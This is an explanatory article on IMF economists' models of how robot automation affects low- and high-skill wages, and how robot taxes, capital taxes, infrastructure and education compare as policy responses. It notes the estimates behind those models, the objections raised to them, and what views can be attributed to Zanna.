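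The assumption that workers cannot change groups matters as much. The economists defend it with US data on men with less than ten years of work experience. College graduates' share of the hours these men worked held steady at 40 percent between 1975 and 2015, even though the premium for skill rose by 80 percent. This is good evidence that the supply of skilled workers responds slowly, but weaker support for holding their number fixed forever, as the long-run results require.

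#### A sector without robots

Model 4 adds a sector of services that robots cannot provide, such as home nursing, yoga or psychotherapy. As incomes rise, people buy more of these services, which should create jobs for low-skill workers. But workers who lose their jobs elsewhere also move into the sector, which holds down prices and pay. In the two runs the paper reports, low-skill workers lose even more over the first decades than in Model 3. The economists did find cases in which both groups' wages rise, but only by a few percent, and only if robots improve very little and do not replace people too easily.

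### How easily do robots replace people?

Nearly all of these results depend on σ2, and in 2018 Berg and colleagues knew of no econometric estimate of it. They calculated a value of 2.13 from Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl's data on information technology. They considered this a poor guide to future robots, which they expected to replace people more easily, and ran the model with values of 2.5 and above. In the 2016 article, they had written that they were "mainly speculating" about emerging trends and that the innovations they had in mind were not yet visible in productivity statistics.

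The initial fall in wages also depends on σ1, so it is less certain than the emphasis on σ2 suggests. The paper cites estimates of σ1 from 0.4 to 1.2 and uses 0.5. If σ2 is 2.5, wages in the benchmark don't fall at first for any σ1 above 0.875. When the economists set σ1 to 1 in a check on Model 2 and leave σ2 at 2.5, automation raises wages slightly from the start. In the other cases they tried, the low-wage phase lasts from 12 to 51 years.

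In *Robots and Wage Polarization*, Adachi (2024) later used the prices of Japanese industrial robots to estimate directly how easily robots replaced US workers in each occupation between 1990 and 2007. The elasticity of substitution is about 2 if it is assumed to be the same in all occupations. If it can vary, it is about 3 in production and material-moving jobs and close to 1 in the rest. This supports the assumption of high substitutability for factory and warehouse workers but not for most other occupations, at least with the machines of that period, which could not write or program. Adachi's elasticity applies within single occupations, so it corresponds only roughly to σ2.

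### New tasks and the average wage

Berg, Buffie and Zanna assume a fixed set of tasks, whereas Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) models an economy in which researchers can either automate old tasks or invent new ones that at first only people can do. Automation makes labor cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable. Unless capital is very cheap relative to labor, the two kinds of innovation can advance together.

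Responding to an earlier draft of this work, Berg and colleagues accepted that the mechanism strengthens the optimists' case, but objected that it leaves the path of actual wages during the transition unclear. They also argued that the labor share recovers only under strong restrictions on technology and an unusual assumption about labor supply. These criticisms of the proof are fair, but the robot model still does not include new tasks, so it cannot show how much difference such tasks would make.

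Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question whether new tasks would protect workers. They break work down into very small mental operations and argue that new jobs only recombine existing operations. A person who writes prompts for an AI system, for example, decides what is wanted, reads the output and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before such systems existed. If machines can perform every such operation, new jobs give workers no lasting protection. In one scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they rise again once capital accumulation catches up. Wages follow a similar path in the robot model, but all households in Korinek and Suh's model own capital, so the temporary fall does not depend on workers who save nothing.

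Caselli and Manning (2017) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *Robot Arithmetic*, published in the *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2019. They prove that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most data suggest they do. If there is only one type of labor, its wage must rise. They assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate, and they compare only steady states.

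Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning do not discuss the robot model, but their analysis mostly agrees with it about the long run. Wages end up higher in the benchmark, and the average wage ends up higher in Model 3. The robot model's decades of low wages occur during the transition, when the return on capital is above normal. Caselli and Manning leave out the transition, but they acknowledge that wages can fall if the interest rate rises. They also prove that all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations, so the disagreement over Model 3 is largely about how many people can leave the jobs that robots take.

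In the robot model, wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one. In a newer model, from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), workers whose tasks AI takes over have to search for jobs in other occupations, so automation can also raise unemployment.

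## Policy responses to automation and Zanna's public position

In the robot model, automation raises total income enough to compensate everyone who loses from it. Berg and colleagues concluded in a 2016 article that a basic income financed by taxes on capital had obvious advantages, but added that globalization and new technology had made it easier for capital to escape taxation.

In 2018 Berg and colleagues calculated the cost of compensating workers in their main simulation, where wages stay below their starting level for 20 years. Transfers covering the whole shortfall would take an average of 32.2 percent of capitalists' additional net income over that period, and between 31 and 55 percent in the first 12 years. The cost peaks at 2.7 percent of GDP in year 6 and falls to 1 percent by year 17.

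The calculation leaves out any damage from raising the money because it assumes that the government pays for the transfers by cutting public services that capitalists enjoy, which does not affect how much they invest. A tax on capital would lower the return on investment. Berg and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that such a tax would be especially damaging in their model because growth there comes from accumulating capital. They also suggested studying a tax on capital in the early years, when returns are unusually high, that would fund ownership shares for workers.

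Zanna and his co-authors doubted that education could be the main remedy. Training unskilled workers would narrow the wage gap, but they questioned whether it could offset such large wage cuts at an acceptable cost, and asked how long those who remained unskilled would have to wait for a raise.

### Taxing robots, capital and profits

In *For the Benefit of All* (2021), Berg, Lahcen Bounader, Nikolay Gueorguiev, Hiroaki Miyamoto, Kenji Moriyama, Ryota Nakatani and Zanna examined the damage that different taxes would do. They extended the 2018 model by letting workers choose how much to work and giving firms enough market power to charge a markup over cost. Each tax raises 1 percent of GDP in its first year, and in most of the simulations the money goes to unskilled workers.

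A tax on robots involves the sharpest trade-off between equity and efficiency. It slows the replacement of unskilled workers, who gain from both higher demand for their work and the transfers. But skilled workers and traditional capital are less productive with fewer robots. After 30 years, average income is about 3 percent lower than without the tax, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is about 2.5 points lower. A consumption tax reduces output much less, but Nakatani, Berg and colleagues (2022) found in a later version of the paper that it also does little to redistribute income.

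The best policy depends on how much a society dislikes inequality. If it dislikes inequality only slightly, the best choice is to cut taxes on unskilled wages and pay for the cut with a higher tax on capital income. If it dislikes inequality more, the robot tax is better. Freezing the unskilled wage at its old level does the most harm, because employers hire fewer unskilled workers and output falls much further than under any of the taxes.

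A tax on the markup does less damage than a tax on capital income, because it falls on profits from market power and does not directly reduce the return on new investment. The IMF recommended taxing excess profits as the most efficient option in a blog post about this research, *Sharing the Gains of Automation* (2021). Berg and colleagues also tried a version in which the markup rises with the number of robots per worker, as it has in US data. A robot tax then weakens firms' market power as well, which recovers some of the lost output. But they described this link between robots and markups as ad hoc. If successful firms tend both to charge more and to buy more robots, taxing robots would not reduce markups.

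Education did poorly in this comparison. The government paid for it with a higher tax on capital income, and output stayed lower than it would have been with no new policy. The loss was smaller than when the same tax paid for transfers, but most of the other policies raised welfare more than education did.

### Tax cuts, infrastructure and education

Berg, Buffie and Zanna were much more favorable to education in *Searching for Wage Growth*, which they wrote with Mariarosaria Comunale and Chris Papageorgiou. The IMF issued the paper in January 2024, and the *Review of Economic Dynamics* published the final version in 2025 with the same main conclusions.

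They compared three ways for a government to use 1.5 percent of GDP: cutting the effective tax rate on corporate profits from 27 to 20 percent, building infrastructure, or expanding higher education. The government pays for each by cutting transfers to capitalists and skilled workers. The starting point resembles the United States. Traditional capital earns 36 percent of national income, robots 4 percent, skilled workers 40 percent and low-skill workers 20 percent, and a skilled worker earns twice as much as a low-skill one. Private capital and infrastructure return 10 percent a year, and education 7 percent.

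The economists ran each policy in a conventional Cobb-Douglas economy, where robots replace people no more easily than other machines do, and in economies where robots replace low-skill workers easily. Their best guess for that elasticity of substitution is 3. With the other elasticities at 1, the long-run changes are:

| | Low-skill wage, conventional economy | Low-skill wage, robot economy | Skilled wage, robot economy | GDP, conventional economy | GDP, robot economy |
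|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cut | +4.0% | +2.1% | +5.0% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Infrastructure | +7.7% | +6.2% | +8.5% | +7.7% | +8.5% |
| Education | +40.6% | +31.0% | −12.0% | +5.4% | +10.0% |

A corporate tax cut lets investors keep more of their returns, so they add capital until the after-tax return is back to normal. In the conventional economy, this raises everyone's wage by 4 percent. The average wage rises just as much in the robot economy, but investors favor robots because the return on them falls only slowly as their number grows. The stock of robots increases by 27 percent and traditional capital by 11 percent. Traditional capital raises demand for both groups of workers, while robots raise it only for the skilled. If the other elasticities are 0.5, which is closer to the economists' estimates, the low-skill wage rises by only 0.3 percent. It falls by 1.2 percent if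 robots replace people even more easily, with an elasticity of 5.

As in the DIG model, infrastructure makes workers more productive and draws in private investment. Here that investment again favors robots and widens the wage gap, but the direct productivity gain is large enough to keep the low-skill wage well above its starting level in every simulation.

Education raises the low-skill wage by making low-skill workers scarcer. The United States spends about 1.3 percent of GDP on public higher education, so the policy more than doubles the budget. In the long run, a quarter of low-skill workers become skilled, and the rest also benefit from having more skilled colleagues and more traditional capital to work with. Investors respond to the shortage by adding 69 percent more robots, so the low-skill wage rises less than in the conventional economy. Robots increase education's effect on GDP,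 however, because they make the additional skilled workers more productive.

The model's equations imply that only about a quarter of the shift into skilled work happens in the first ten years, and half in the first 23. The tax cut also works slowly. In the simulation that the economists traced year by year, it had raised the low-skill wage by only 0.2 percent after 20 years.

#### Which policy is best?

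Infrastructure spending raises welfare more than the tax cut does in every simulation. Public and private investment both earn at least 10 percent, but savers consume part of a tax cut, whereas the government invests the whole sum.

Education's rank depends on how much policymakers value the future and the incomes of the poor. If they discount the future at 6 percent a year, as households in the model do, and give the poor no extra weight, infrastructure ranks first. With the other elasticities at 0.5, education overtakes infrastructure once the discount rate drops below about 4.5 percent. With those elasticities at 1, the rate has to fall to about 3 percent before education beats even the tax cut. Governments often use rates this low to judge public projects. British Treasury guidance, which the economists cite, implies 2 to 3.6 percent. Giving extra weight to the incomes of the poor also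 puts education first in most cases.

The economists also tried a model in which skilled and low-skill workers can replace each other more easily. Education then raises the low-skill wage by 23 percent instead of 31, still far more than the other two policies do. In two of the original simulations, education created so many skilled workers that their wage would have fallen below the low-skill wage. The economists left those results out and used a smaller policy, worth 1 percent of GDP, to compare welfare.

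Berg and colleagues also estimated how easily robots replace low-skill workers, which they had been unable to do in 2018. From US data for 1967–2020, they obtained an elasticity of 2.54, with a margin of error from 2.46 to 2.63. The estimate supports their assumption less firmly than this narrow range suggests. They used computers, software and communications equipment to represent robots, which leaves out industrial robots and AI. The estimate also relies on long trends in the data, which failed a standard test of whether trends are related or just happen to move together.

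The paper resolves only some of the doubts about education from 2018. Education is worth its cost if the assumptions hold, but low-skill workers would still wait decades for most of the benefit. It is also unclear whether education could make up for the losses from automation. A 31 percent rise in the low-skill wage would nearly reverse the smallest fall in the 2018 simulations (26 percent). After the largest fall (56 percent), even the 47 percent rise in the most favorable simulation would leave the wage about a third below where it began. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate simulations.

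### Objections

The case for education assumes that a much larger university system would turn people into skilled workers at the same rate as the present one, but the additional students might benefit less than those who already attend. Berg and colleagues reply that education still does well even if its direct return is only 30 to 40 percent of the return on infrastructure, provided policymakers care a little about the poor. They mention this in a footnote and offer the results on request.

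The 2021 paper assumed that spending another 1 percent of GDP on education would move only 2.2 percent of the population into skilled work. The 2024 calibration implies a long-run shift of about 8 percent of workers for the same money. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers, and the footnote suggests that the economists did not regard the higher figure as essential.

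The two papers also assume different ways of funding education. In the 2024 paper, the government cuts transfers in a way that does not change anyone's decisions, which isolates the effect of each policy but understates the cost of all of them. In the 2021 paper, the government taxes capital income, and the lost investment outweighs education's contribution to output. A real government would probably have to raise money in ways closer to the 2021 tax.

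Neither paper tests how much a capital tax would raise if owners could move their money abroad. The 2021 paper models an economy without foreign trade or investment and leaves tax competition between countries for future work. The 2024 paper allows borrowing from abroad but simulates only a cut in the capital tax. Its results are still relevant to the 2018 conjecture. That cut raises GDP by 4 percent in the conventional economy and 5 percent in the robot economy, so a tax increase would presumably also reduce output more where robots are important. But low-skill workers would bear little of that loss, because their wage depends less on the tax. If they received the revenue, initially 1.5 percent of GDP, it would be worth about 7.5 percent of their income, against a wage loss of perhaps 2 percent. The economists did not run this simulation, and capital flight would reduce the revenue.

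The most serious objection is that AI may also replace educated workers. Albanesi and colleagues (2024) note that AI can automate non-routine work such as giving medical advice and writing computer code, which earlier computers and industrial robots could not do. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that systems like ChatGPT may affect workers differently from the robots in their model, but expect their main results to hold. That seems right for infrastructure, which makes every kind of worker more productive, but is much less convincing for education. If AI replaces graduates, a larger university system would train people for the jobs AI is taking, and the main reason for ranking education first would no longer apply.

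Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, dispute that technology is the main cause of low wages. They blame policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, and argue that typical wages would have grown even less since 1979 without new technology. The models cannot settle this dispute because they assume employers have no power to hold wages down. A wage floor therefore always reduces employment in them, as it does in the 2021 paper. A later IMF model, presented by Era Dabla-Norris, adds job search and unemployment to the robot capital of the 2018 paper.

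### What can be attributed to Zanna

Zanna's published views on automation policy come from joint work. Most of the papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order does not indicate who contributed what. The working papers carry a notice that their views are not necessarily those of the IMF, and the 2016 article has a similar one. Berg, not Zanna, gave the interview for the IMF's podcast about that article.

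Zanna co-wrote the 2016 statement that the case for a public policy response is strong, and the later rankings of taxes and public investment. Those rankings do not show which policy he would choose, because they depend on how much weight a government gives to equality and to the future, which the economists leave to policymakers. The joint papers on automation contain no statement about AI safety or catastrophic risk, but that omission is not evidence of his views on either.
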